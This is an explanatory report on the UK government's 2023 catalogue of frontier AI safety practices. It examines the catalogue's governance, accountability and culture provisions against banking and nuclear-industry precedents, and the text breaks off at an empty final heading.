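# Governance and culture in the UK's 2023 Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety

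## How the UK came to ask AI companies for their safety policies

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is a catalogue of 42 safety practices for companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 27 October 2023, five days before governments, AI companies and researchers met at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. Several leading companies published outlines of their safety policies on the same day. The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked them for these in September.

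Most of the 42 practices are technical, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or watermarking the images it makes. A few concern the company itself, such as who approves a risky decision, who checks that person's judgement, and how seriously staff take the chance that they are wrong. The government did not require companies to adopt any of the practices.

### Frontier AI and the people responsible for it

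DSIT defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. "General-purpose" excludes software built for a single task, such as reading X-rays. Older models stop meeting the definition as better ones appear. In autumn 2023 it covered OpenAI's GPT-4, which Microsoft named as a frontier model in its reply to the government.

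Some companies used "frontier" to mean future models. Google DeepMind (2023), Google's AI laboratory, applied the term to a coming generation of models that it hoped would far exceed those in use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote of models that "will exceed" the best existing ones. Their answers may therefore describe safeguards that were not yet in place. Google DeepMind told Donelan that some of her questions concerned practices it was still building or exploring.

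DSIT is the ministry that leads on AI policy. On 19 September 2023, Donelan described its preparations for the summit to MPs in a written statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The statement partly covered the Frontier AI Taskforce, an expert team within the department for which the government had announced £100 million. Ministers had changed its name from the Foundation Model Taskforce on 7 September to stress its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. Its advisers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. The Taskforce relied on partnerships with the companies whose models it meant to study.

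On 26 October, the day before the catalogue came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) as the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told the chair of a House of Lords committee that the change was a transition to "a more permanent structure".

### Why the government asked instead of legislating

The government had set out its general approach to regulating AI in a March 2023 white paper, a document that presents proposed policy. It proposed five principles to govern AI, promised to monitor the risks centrally, and left room to adapt the framework as the technology changed. Existing regulators began to act on the white paper in their own fields. The competition authority reviewed the market for large AI models, the medicines regulator published plans for AI in medical devices, and the nuclear regulator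 ran a trial. None of them worked mainly on the safety of general-purpose models. More than 400 individuals and organisations responded to the consultation, and ministers delayed their reply until after the summit.

The case for voluntary measures rested largely on timing. DSIT argued in the catalogue that the technology was progressing very quickly while safety processes were still developing, and it warned that some of the listed practices might prove infeasible or undesirable. On that view, a law passed in 2023 could have locked in the wrong practices. Officials also wanted to avoid stifling innovation among smaller firms, so they wrote for a very small number of companies at the cutting edge. They expected publicity to partly substitute for regulation, since openness about safety would raise public trust and so encourage people to use AI.

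In the UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, ministers warned that future models could exceed human understanding and even human control. That warning fits poorly with leaving safeguards to the companies' discretion, and at least one company, Microsoft, used its reply to support a globally coordinated licensing regime for the development and deployment of highly capable frontier models. Donelan kept to the voluntary approach. After that autumn's King's Speech, MPs on a UK Parliament committee asked her whether to expect an AI bill in the new session, and she said no.

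### The September request and its nine headings

On 4 September the UK government (2023) announced that the summit would include discussions on how to put risk-reducing measures into practice at frontier AI companies. One of the summit's five objectives was to identify what individual organisations should do to increase safety. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists leading AI companies as invitees, along with governments, civil society groups and researchers. Those companies' existing policies were an obvious place to start, and Donelan wrote to ask for them in September.

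The UK technology secretary asked AI companies about their policies in nine areas. Officials explained each area in a line on the company-policies page that accompanies the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took six of the nine from voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023. Meta (2023), the owner of Facebook, quoted three of those commitments in its reply: sharing information about dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), and rewarding people who report weaknesses. Each corresponds to one of the British areas.

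| Heading in the catalogue | In plain words | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Decide in advance which levels of risk require which safeguards, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are missing | Added by the UK |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Measure what a model can do, and have testers attack it as an adversary would | July 2023 |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Tell governments, other companies and users what they need to know about models and incidents | July 2023 |
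| Security controls including securing model weights | Keep thieves and spies away from the model and the systems around it | July 2023 |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Give outsiders a clear way to report flaws | July 2023 |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Help people tell whether an AI made or altered a piece of content | July 2023 |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Study the dangers, and share the findings | July 2023 |
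| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Watch for harmful use after release, block it, and be ready to withdraw the model | Added by the UK |
| Data input controls and audits | Check the training data for material that could make the model more dangerous | Added by the UK |

DSIT used the word "additional" in the catalogue only for misuse monitoring and data controls. It put responsible capability scaling first, as a framework that draws on the other eight areas. A company that follows this framework sets out in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work.

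Under the headings borrowed from the July commitments, companies could report progress on promises they had already made. Microsoft began each section by noting how the subject related to those commitments, and in *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), the blog post accompanying its reply, it described the summit as building on that work. Meta, at least, had less to report under the headings the UK added. For misuse monitoring, it wrote only "See response above."

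### What governance, accountability and culture mean

Neither governance nor culture is among the catalogue's nine headings. Governance is the last of seven practices under responsible capability scaling, and culture has no practice of its own. DSIT defined seven key terms at the front of the catalogue, including "safety" (the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI), but did not define governance, accountability or culture.

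In ordinary use, governance means how an organisation makes and checks decisions, including which committee may approve a release, who can overrule it, and what information reaches the board. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and answer for the result. Safety culture means the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously people in an organisation treat safety, including whether they report problems.

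Suppose a tester finds, two days before a launch, that the new model is good at breaking into computer networks. Governance determines who receives the finding and whether that person can stop the launch. If the launch goes ahead and criminals exploit the model, accountability determines who has to answer for it. Whether the tester mentions the finding at all depends a good deal on culture. A questionnaire can establish fairly easily whether a company has a review committee, but it is much less useful for finding out whether the tester would speak up.

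### Who helped to write the catalogue

DSIT thanked nine organisations for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions or suggesting practices:

- Ada Lovelace Institute
- Alan Turing Institute
- Alignment Research Center
- British Computer Society (BCS)
- Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University
- Centre for the Governance of AI
- Centre for Long Term Resilience
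- Future of Life Institute
- RAND Corporation

It also thanked four academics from the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI: John Tasioulas, Nigel Shadbolt, Caroline Green and Jeremias Adams-Prassl.

The contributors are mostly research institutes and policy groups that work on AI. They include no regulator or operator from aviation or nuclear power, although both industries have long experience of organising companies around safety. Some of the early praise came from a contributor, BCS. In the government's press release, Adam Leon Smith of BCS welcomed the catalogue as setting "a new bar for research and development".

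DSIT showed the text to the companies as well before publishing it, but gave no date for doing so.

### What the companies were answering

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noted in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) that it had also given its answers in a letter dated 5 October. DSIT published its catalogue of 42 practices 22 days later.

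The other replies also support this, but less precisely. Google DeepMind also replied by letter and referred to "the questions in your letter". AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists Meta's reply under 20 October and the one from OpenAI (2023) under 26 October, though these could be the dates when the texts were either written or posted.

Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all used the heading "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse", where DSIT's published heading is "preventing and monitoring model misuse". All three also wrote "priority research and investment on societal, safety and security risks", where DSIT published "prioritising research on risks posed by AI". The companies are unlikely to have chosen the same phrases independently. They probably took them from Donelan's September letter, and DSIT revised the headings afterwards. The revision mattered somewhat,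 because a company asked about monitoring after release has little reason to describe how it prevents misuse.

In its reply, Google DeepMind described the request as covering "7 areas", but it addressed all nine subjects, merging two of them, and added a section on "AI for Good". Anthropic and Microsoft both counted nine, so the seven looks like a mistake or an unusual way of counting.

The companies were therefore answering questions under nine headings, not responding to a published list of 42 practices. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* statement seems to reproduce one of those questions, since its section on scaling opens with a request to "share any draft or enacted policy documents" on how the company manages risk. Some companies may have seen a draft of the catalogue while they were finishing their replies. Even so, a company that left out a practice such as board approval of its safety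 policy had not necessarily considered and rejected it. The omission is still informative, because a company with a strong arrangement of that kind had good reason to mention it, but it is weaker evidence than a refusal would be.

### Six companies or seven

The government's publications give two different counts of the companies. Its press release of 27 October named six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Press Association reporters named the same six that morning in LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). The government's page collecting the company policies adds a seventh, Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. The UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023), on the summit's website, also lists all seven and links to each company's answers under the same nine headings.

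The dates probably explain the gap. AGORA dates the statement from Inflection (2023) to 30 October, three days after the press release and two days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. Officials seem to have added it to a page still dated 27 October. So six companies had published by the day the catalogue appeared, and seven by the start of the summit.

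## What the catalogue asked on accountability and governance

The seventh practice under responsible capability scaling is the only one of the catalogue's 42 devoted to how a company governs itself. In its full text, which is about 120 words long, the UK government suggested that the board sign off the company's scaling policy, that named individuals be accountable for key decisions, and that different people hold different roles in managing risk. It also wanted outsiders to have some way to verify that the company follows its policy. A one-line summary earlier in the catalogue adds record-keeping and independent audits, which the full text does not mention.

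The other six practices in the group depend on this one. A company can promise in advance to delay any model that is too capable at fraud, but somebody still has to read the test results, decide that they trigger the delay, and accept the financial cost. DSIT wanted accountability "especially in evaluating capabilities thresholds", which is when these decisions have to be made.

Some of the thinking seems to have come from ARC Evals, a group at the Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. A month before the catalogue appeared, the group's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed accountability as one of five components of a good scaling policy. Both texts use the phrase "executed as intended", and DSIT thanked the Alignment Research Center for its help. ARC Evals also wanted third parties to be able to criticise the policy, and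 companies to avoid changing it in a rushed or opaque way. DSIT partly covered outside criticism elsewhere, by suggesting that companies publish their risk thresholds. It encouraged them to refine those thresholds over time but set out no procedure for changing the policy itself.

### Board sign-off

A board of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive. If the directors have read, questioned and approved the scaling policy, a chief executive who ignores it is defying the people with that power. Without their approval, the policy may be only an understanding between the safety team and the chief executive, who can drop it when it would delay or block a launch.

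DSIT suggested that the board sign off only the policy. It did not suggest that directors approve individual launches, see test results or vote on later amendments, so a board could do all that DSIT asked in one meeting. Under security controls, by contrast, DSIT proposed board-level responsibility for protective security, with regular contact across the business.

Directors can also approve a document that they do not understand. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) addresses this problem in its *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017). When a senior manager has taken part in a collective decision, the FCA considers whether they studied the relevant matters first and contributed with reasonable care, skill and diligence. A manager who approved a paper without reading it would fall short. The board of an AI company could hold itself to the same standard by questioning the people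 who ran the tests before it votes.

Companies can also require board approval in particular cases, as Anthropic did in its 2026 policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board must approve the company's risk report if the decision to proceed is based partly on the model adding little to existing risks.

### Named accountability

When a committee makes a bad decision, each member can say that the group decided. Naming one person in advance as responsible for the decision removes that excuse. It may also improve the decision, since someone who expects to explain it later has a reason to ask for evidence before making it.

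The UK applies this idea to banks through the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect in March 2016 after a parliamentary commission on banking standards recommended reform. A bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function. It submits a statement of the areas the person will manage and resubmits it whenever those responsibilities change significantly. The bank also keeps a "responsibilities map" of its governance arrangements, which shows how it has divided responsibilities among individuals. A regulator can use the map to look for activities that nobody manages.

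If the bank then breaks a regulatory requirement, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority can take action against the manager in charge of the activity. The regulator has to prove that the bank broke the requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a competent person in the same position would have taken. Because the regulator must judge those steps by the circumstances at the time, a bad outcome alone does not make the manager guilty.

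Much of the FCA's guidance on reasonable steps would suit an AI company. A manager may delegate a task only to someone with the skill and seniority to do it, and must keep overseeing it. A manager who lacks expertise should seek adequate explanations and, where appropriate, an independent expert's opinion. The FCA also considers whether the manager paid too little attention to highly profitable transactions or the people behind them; the nearest equivalent in an AI company is the flagship model that everyone wants to release.

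DSIT covered all this in six words, "named individual accountability for key decisions". It did not say who should know the names, although in another practice it suggested telling government which teams and individuals take part at each stage of risk management. It also set no consequence for a bad decision. In banking, a regulator imposes the consequence, and only after the bank has broken a requirement. The catalogue created no requirements, so a person named under it would have answered mainly to their employer. Anthropic, for example, later committed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to keeping the post of Responsible Scaling Officer.

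In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), ministers also concluded that several of the banking regime's statutory requirements burdened firms without further improving governance or conduct. The government and the regulators aim to halve the regime's burden on firms. Ministers plan to repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own, a change that will require an act of Parliament. Some of the strongest complaints concerned the related Certification Regime, which covers less senior staff. Firms described thousands of assessments every year, and several respondents called the resulting certificate a formality.

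Ministers still intend to keep individual accountability for senior managers. The experience suggests that an AI company would do better to name a few people with real authority than to name everyone who works on a model.

### Separated roles

DSIT introduced internal checks and balances with the words "most importantly", an emphasis it gave nothing else in the practice. A team that has spent a year building a model is badly placed to judge whether the model is too dangerous to sell, because even honest members may read an ambiguous test result in its favour.

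Many banks and other large companies divide the work of managing risk using the three lines model. Operational managers, the first line, run the business and are responsible for the risks it creates. Risk and compliance specialists, the second line, advise those managers, monitor their work and challenge their judgement. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether both groups are doing their jobs. They report to the board so that the executives they examine cannot easily silence them.

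In a frontier AI company, the managers who train and release the model would be responsible for its risks. A separate risk team would set the thresholds and interpret the test results. Some months after a launch, an internal auditor would check the file to see whether the company had followed its own policy.

DSIT wrote only of "thoughtful separation of roles", without mentioning the three lines model or any other, so companies can decide how far to go. Separating roles is difficult because few people understand a new frontier model well, and most of them helped to build it. A risk team that works apart from the developers may test the model poorly and miss an ability that the developers could have drawn out. One workable compromise is to have the developers help with the testing while someone else interprets the results.

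### External verification, audits and records

A company can adopt all of these arrangements and still mislead the public about its models. In the week of the summit, Jack Stilgoe warned in *Figuring on Biggering* that responsible capability scaling could not be trusted to produce an honest assessment of AI risk. DSIT's main safeguard against that danger was one sentence in the seventh practice, in which it asked for verification mechanisms that would make outsiders more confident that companies carry out their scaling policies as intended.

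Some researchers consider verification the most important part of the seventh practice. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) divided DSIT's guidance on scaling into 27 detailed recommendations. Four researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, each picked the six they thought essential for a scaling policy to significantly reduce catastrophic risk. They kept the recommendations that at least half of them had picked. Verification was the only part of the seventh practice they kept.

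That result reflects the judgement of four colleagues with six choices each. The rest of the practice still matters, because an outside auditor needs documents to read and a responsible person to question. But the group had a good reason for its choice, because without external verification, outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether the promised safeguards exist.

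Anderson-Samways and colleagues also separated checking a company's test methods from checking its results. An outside biologist might confirm that a test for knowledge of biological weapons is well designed without learning how a particular model scored. The company could then misread the result or keep quiet about it. The researchers wanted outsiders to check both the methods and the results. Even that would not establish whether the company then did what its policy required, which DSIT's sentence covers.

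For comparison, they pointed to aviation, where aircraft makers inspect their suppliers and government authorities are supposed to inspect the makers. They traced the blowout of a panel on an Alaska Airlines plane to failures in this chain of inspections.

Financial audit is the more familiar model for the "independent audits" in DSIT's summary line. Large British companies must have an outside auditor examine their accounts and publish an opinion on them. The auditor works to established standards and can compare the accounts with invoices and bank statements. In 2023, nobody had agreed equivalent standards for auditing a scaling policy, and DSIT described the market for third-party AI audits as "nascent".

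DSIT was much more specific about outside testing of the models themselves. It wanted evaluators to have enough time, access to versions of the model without safeguards, and permission to discuss their findings, subject to some restrictions. It also asked companies to structure their relationship with evaluators to minimise conflicts of interest. Even under these conditions, an evaluator who found that a model was dangerous might still not know whether the company's directors had heard about it.

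Establishing what a manager was actually responsible for requires records. For bank managers, the FCA looks at minutes, emails, telephone recordings and organisation charts as well as the official statement. An AI company could keep a simple log for each major release, recording the test results, who saw them, any objections, the decision and the reasons for it. The log would make it harder for executives to claim that nobody had told them, and it would protect a manager who asked the right questions but was unlucky. DSIT asked companies to document security incidents and their checks on training data, but it did not describe a record of decisions.

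### Governance requests under other headings

Other parts of DSIT's catalogue contain several more requests related to governance. Most concern what a company should tell government, and when.

| When | What DSIT suggested telling government |
|---|---|
| Before training a model | What the model is for, how much computing power the company will use, and why the risk of training it is acceptable |
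| During training | Significant changes to the model or its risks, including any dangerous abilities that emerge |
| When a model meets a risk threshold | That it has done so, and what safeguards the company proposes |
| Before release | That the safeguards are in place, and what risk remains |
| At release | Test results, the expertise and independence of the testers, and the governance steps that the company took |
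| Regularly, for example every 12 months | How the company's internal governance works |
| After an incident or near miss | What happened, who was responsible for responding, and how the company could have avoided it |

The regular report on governance would serve a similar purpose to a bank's responsibilities map. Officials could look for gaps, such as a testing team whose findings reach nobody with the power to stop a launch. DSIT suggested that companies could also publish the report without its sensitive details. However, a company could release several models and reorganise its safety team in the year between reports.

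DSIT defined reportable incidents broadly, to include any breach of the company's security and any case in which an AI system, released or not, causes or nearly causes substantial harm. Near misses are worth reporting because they can expose the same weaknesses as disasters without the damage. DSIT did not say how much harm is "substantial". It asked companies to report signs of more severe risks as soon as possible but set no deadline.

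DSIT acknowledged that governments were still considering which institutions should receive this information, and it used "relevant government authorities" to cover bodies that might not yet exist.

Some information is too dangerous to publish, such as a method for getting weapons advice from a model. But a company could also use safety as an excuse to hide information that is merely embarrassing. DSIT therefore suggested that companies write policies on what to publish, what to share only with governments and what to withhold. An independent panel of experts from several disciplines could guide and oversee those policies. DSIT did not say who would appoint the panel or whether it could overrule the company.

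The remaining requests concern emergencies after release. In the section on misuse, DSIT suggested that a company decide in advance what kinds of misuse would justify withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version, who must approve the step, and how quickly the company would act. DSIT also recommended periodic dry runs and warning users that withdrawal might be necessary. A company that has never rehearsed a withdrawal may discover only during an emergency that a hospital depends on the model it is withdrawing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies' policies against the catalogue in October 2023 and found that none met this set of recommendations.

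These preparations work only while the company controls access to the model. Once it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies.

### A threshold crossed a week before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a new model next Monday. Its scaling policy sets a fraud threshold of 20 successes in 100 attempts to persuade simulated bank customers to send money. If the model reaches the threshold, the company may release it only with a filter that blocks fraudulent conversations. This Monday, with the filter not ready, a tester reports that the model succeeded 31 times.

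In the first case, the company has adopted all the practices. The tester sends the result to the head of risk, who does not report to the head of product. She confirms that the model has met the threshold. The head of product objects in writing that the simulated customers are more gullible than real ones. The chief technology officer, whom the company has named as accountable for releases, must decide. She reads the objection and asks an outside evaluator to repeat the test. The evaluator gets 28, so she postpones the launch, as the board-approved policy requires.

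The company's log now contains both test results, the objection, the decision and her reasons. The company tells the government that it is building a filter and that the model has met the threshold. Three weeks later the filter works, and the success rate falls to 4 in 100. The company updates the government and releases the model with a public summary of the tests. Later, an outside auditor compares the log with the policy. If criminals find a way around the filter, the company already knows who can approve a withdrawal, and its staff have practised one.

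A weak point in these arrangements is that the board could meet on Wednesday and raise the threshold from 20 to 40. The launch could then go ahead on Monday in full compliance with the policy. The seventh practice would not require the board to wait, consult anyone or announce the change.

METR had considered a related case, in which a cautious company continues past its own limits because less careful rivals are racing ahead. It wanted such a company to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities explicitly that it was making an exception and that its work was no longer safe, but DSIT included no equivalent.

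In a version of this company with the same threshold but none of the governance practices, the tester posts the result in the project's chat channel. The head of product sees it, decides the simulated customers are too gullible, and carries on. The chief executive has heard that "testing is done" and assumes somebody would have told him about a serious problem. A safety researcher is worried but does not know whom to approach or whether anyone has the authority to delay the launch.

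The company releases the model on Monday without the filter, although nobody decided to waive it. The only record is a chat thread. Neither the government nor the company's customers know about the test. Two months later, banks trace a wave of fraud to the model. The company's managers spend several days arguing about who may withdraw it and which customers would lose service. The company cannot tell journalists who approved the launch.

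The second company's chief executive might still have read the chat thread and stopped the launch himself. The first company could also release a dangerous model if its tests missed the danger. But the practices make the outcome depend less on one person happening to notice a problem and being willing to act on it.

### What DSIT left undefined

The example works partly because it supplies details the catalogue lacks. DSIT never said which decisions are "key". Its background to the scaling practices listed questions that deserve care, such as which models to develop, what data to train them on, and whether and how to release them, but did not connect that list to named accountability. A company could name one person as accountable for releases and nobody for training, even though DSIT warned that criminals might steal a dangerous model before its release.

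Two less visible decisions matter just as much. Someone has to decide whether a test result meets a threshold, and if they decide it does not, none of the later safeguards apply. Someone also has to accept the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. DSIT recommended assessing that risk but did not say who should have the authority to accept it. In banking, the regulators specify which senior functions the regime covers, so a bank cannot leave out the inconvenient ones.

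DSIT also left open how independent the checkers should be. It asked for outside evaluators of models to have independence of judgement "as far as practically possible", but for people inside the company it offered only the phrase about thoughtful separation. It did not say who should appoint the checkers, who could dismiss them, or whether their pay could depend on a successful launch. A head of risk who reports to the head of product has a separate role but may be no freer to object than the product team.

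The catalogue is loosest on verification. A company could invite an auditor to inspect its decision log, or it could publish a two-page summary of its own procedures. Either might increase outsiders' confidence to some degree, and DSIT set no minimum. It did not say which outsiders need that confidence, how often they should check, or what should happen if they find that the company has broken its policy. A company's own rules for outside review can be narrow. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, as GovAI describes it, an independent third party reviews the company's risk report if both the model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted".

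## What the catalogue said about culture, and what it left out

The UK government used the word "culture" twice in the catalogue, once in a passage on assessing risk and once in a passage on security. Most of its other suggestions about staff are about theft. It said very little that would help an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release.

### Uncertainty and security

Under risk assessment, DSIT suggested that companies create a culture that takes seriously "the significant uncertainty" behind predictions about frontier models. Suppose a tester spends a week trying to make a model write working malware, and fails. A careful team records that she could not do it in a week, but a team about to launch the model may write that it cannot produce malware, which her test did not establish.

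DSIT gave companies good reasons for this caution. It noted that many properties of a model had no accepted test, and that a fixed set of tests was unlikely to detect every risk reliably. It therefore suggested that companies also consider "concerning and unexpected observations" from exploratory work. The people who decide whether to launch a model will hear about such observations only if someone volunteers them, and DSIT did not say how companies could encourage this.

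In the section on security controls, DSIT called it "crucial" to establish a positive security culture, in which leaders would set an example and staff across a project would know enough about AI security to understand the consequences of their decisions. Developers, system owners and senior leaders would receive training. DSIT acknowledged that AI development and cyber security are different skills, and that building a team with both would take time.

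A good security culture keeps attackers away from the model. It does not tell the company whether to release it.

### Measures against insiders

DSIT's fullest advice on employees appears under insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal from the company or help others to do so. DSIT warned that hostile groups see recruiting insiders as an attractive way to obtain valuable material. At a frontier AI company, the most valuable material is probably the model weights, which a thief could run without the company's safeguards.

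DSIT suggested that companies assign responsibility for protective security at board level and screen everyone with access to their assets, including temporary and contract workers, at a level that suits each role. It also suggested security training for all workers, clear reporting procedures and guidelines for escalating problems. It recommended monitoring staff throughout their careers so that the company could deal with security problems or personal problems that might affect their work.

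These are ordinary precautions for a company with valuable secrets, but they would do little to help the tester in the fraud example, who finds a dangerous result a week before launch. Her company would at least have a written reporting procedure that staff could find and understand. It could easily extend that procedure to unsafe releases, but DSIT did not suggest this, and a security officer focused on theft and espionage may tell her that the launch is not his responsibility.

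The same measures could even work against her. DSIT listed a company's assessments, including information about unsafe capabilities, among the assets to protect. If her managers ignored the result and she copied it for a regulator, a monitoring programme might flag her just as it would flag a thief. Companies have good reason to guard such files, which could show criminals how to misuse the model. But the more tightly a company guards them, the more its staff need an approved way to take a concern further.

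### Older guidance from nuclear power and banking

Other industries had worked on these problems for decades. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in their report on the Chernobyl disaster. Their later report for the agency, *Safety Culture* (1991), defines it as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". According to the report, safety culture depends on both the framework of policies and practices that managers provide and how staff respond to it.

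Financial regulators developed a similar idea after the 2008 crisis. The Financial Stability Board (2014), which coordinates national financial authorities, issued guidance to help supervisors assess risk culture, and called weak risk culture a root cause of the crisis. Its consultation draft, *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), had named four signs of a sound risk culture: leaders' example, accountability, open challenge to decisions, and incentives. Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England, chaired the organisation, so the approach was not new to British officials.

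Compared with this guidance, the catalogue lacks protection for whistleblowers, an internal channel for safety concerns, any discussion of staff pay or the pressure to launch, and a way to assess culture.

### Leaders and deadlines

The IAEA wanted nuclear operators to tell all staff, in a written policy, that safety overrides production and project schedules if necessary. It expected managers to show that they meant it. If a safety problem delayed a reactor's restart, for example, they should discuss the delay with staff to explain the priority. The IAEA also wanted plants to employ enough experienced people so that work wasn't rushed, and suggested checking whether each plant had a clear policy on overtime.

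Besides the preparations to pause, DSIT said that companies might need to delay a release until defensive tools were ready. It did not discuss the commercial pressure that could stop a company from pausing or waiting. It asked companies to give outside evaluators enough time but did not ask them to do the same for their own testers, who are probably under more pressure to meet the deadline.

The Financial Stability Board was more direct about money and power. Its draft said directors should identify the parts of the business that are hardest to manage safely, such as unusually profitable ones, and make sure that someone challenges the people running them. It also called for ways to reduce the influence of dominant personalities. Both ideas would suit an AI start-up whose founder is impatient to launch its flagship model.

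The draft also covers middle managers, because good behaviour by senior leaders is not enough. A chief executive may speak sincerely about safety at every staff meeting, but a tester will soon stop reporting bad results if their team leader sighs at each one.

### Speaking up

The IAEA suggested asking whether junior staff can report safety concerns directly to the plant manager, whether they know that they can, and whether managers reward and publicly recognise people who raise concerns. Some of its questions for research organisations would suit an AI company's testing team. They cover how researchers report new information that may invalidate an earlier safety analysis, and where they can appeal if the first report has no effect.

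Even the IAEA did not explicitly forbid reprisals. It came closest when it warned managers not to discipline people in ways that encourage them to hide errors.

DSIT's nearest equivalent was to suggest that companies keep lines of communication open, internally and externally, for feedback on product security. An employee could use such a line to report that hackers can extract customers' data from a model, but it is less clear whether she could use it to say that the whole launch is reckless.

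DSIT was more generous to people outside the company:

- Security researchers who report vulnerabilities would receive legal safe harbour, which protects them from legal action for doing so.
- Users would be able to appeal if the company restricted their access to a model.
- Companies would not refuse access to outside researchers because of past or expected criticism.

An academic who criticised a company could therefore expect some protection under the catalogue. An employee who made the same criticism could not.

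### Near misses

The catalogue compares best on near misses. DSIT suggested that companies not only report them to government but also publish the main details and share some of those details with other companies.

The nuclear guidance deals more with learning inside the organisation. The IAEA wanted operators to analyse every significant event closely with the staff concerned, and suggested consulting them on the final report. It encouraged people to report their own mistakes, even those they had corrected immediately and that had no detectable effect. Managers could still discipline someone for gross negligence or repeated failings, but they would treat most errors as experience others could learn from. The Financial Stability Board wanted bank directors to have failures and near failures reviewed at other firms as well as their own.

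This internal work matters because a company can report only the near misses it knows about. Suppose an engineer accidentally gives an untested model internet access and notices within a minute. She may be the only person who knows. If she expects a reprimand, she has good reason to keep quiet, and if she does, the government will never receive the report DSIT wanted.

### Pay and promotion

The IAEA wanted incentives at nuclear plants to depend on safety performance as well as output. It suggested including attitude to safety in annual appraisals and checking whether that attitude had ever been a significant factor in a promotion.

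A bank trader can collect a bonus for a seemingly profitable trade long before it goes wrong. The Financial Stability Board therefore wanted pay to reflect possible future risks as well as those that had already led to losses.

AI companies have a similar problem. Staff at start-ups often own shares, which may gain value after a successful launch, while the harm from a dangerous model might appear only months later. A tester whose result delays the launch could cost her colleagues money and be unable to prove that she prevented any harm.

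DSIT discussed rewarding outsiders who find flaws, as software companies do through "bug bounty" programmes, but did not mention staff pay, bonuses or promotion.

### Measuring culture

The IAEA expected people throughout the nuclear industry to read its description of a good safety culture and say, "But this is what we do already". So it added an appendix of more than 140 questions to prompt self-examination, and warned against using them as a yes-or-no checklist.

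Some of the questions would be difficult to answer convincingly without the right habits. The IAEA suggested asking, for example, whether staff can give examples that illustrate the safety policy, and what an operator would do if a step in a written procedure seemed wrong. An AI company could ask its testers similar questions. It could also ask them to name a launch that it had delayed for safety. If nobody could, there might have been no need for a delay, but the company's directors would have reason to investigate.

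The Financial Stability Board wanted supervisors to examine how each bank assessed its own culture, for instance through employee surveys, independent reviews and internal reporting. It also told supervisors to look for the causes of the problems they found. If traders at a bank keep exceeding their limits, a supervisor should ask why their colleagues tolerate it. Some authorities had consulted or hired behavioural psychologists for this work. The Board did not define a good or bad culture, partly because corporate and national cultures differ.

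The IAEA has since published a model of the traits of a strong nuclear safety culture, which organisations can use to set goals and measure progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*.

DSIT suggested no survey, interview or review of this kind. It proposed a regular report on internal governance, from which officials could learn who reports to whom but not whether people are honest with each other.

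### The case for leaving culture out

DSIT did not explain these omissions, but there are reasonable grounds for some. Culture is hard to define. The IAEA's advisers admitted in 1991 that there was no consensus on what safety culture meant, and RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, wrote in *What is safety culture?* that there was still no universal definition or model.

DSIT also had little time, because it had to publish before the Bletchley Park summit. The IAEA's advisers took five years to get from the term "safety culture" to a guide for assessing it, and the Financial Stability Board finished its guidance on risk culture more than five years after the 2008 financial crisis.

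Britain also had no supervisor to check the culture of AI companies. The Financial Stability Board wrote for officials who already had access to a bank's staff and information, and who could compare the directors' account with their own findings. If DSIT had written to companies asking whether they had a good safety culture, they would certainly have said yes, and DSIT would have had to take their word for it.

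An official request might even have done some harm, because companies could have commissioned a staff survey, published a flattering score and changed nothing. The Financial Stability Board also worried that banks would manage culture as a compliance exercise, which is one reason it wanted supervisors to draw on evidence from all their work.

Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal is largely a matter for employment law, which DSIT could not change with a voluntary list. Some lawmakers later worked on such protections for staff at AI companies.

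### The case for including more

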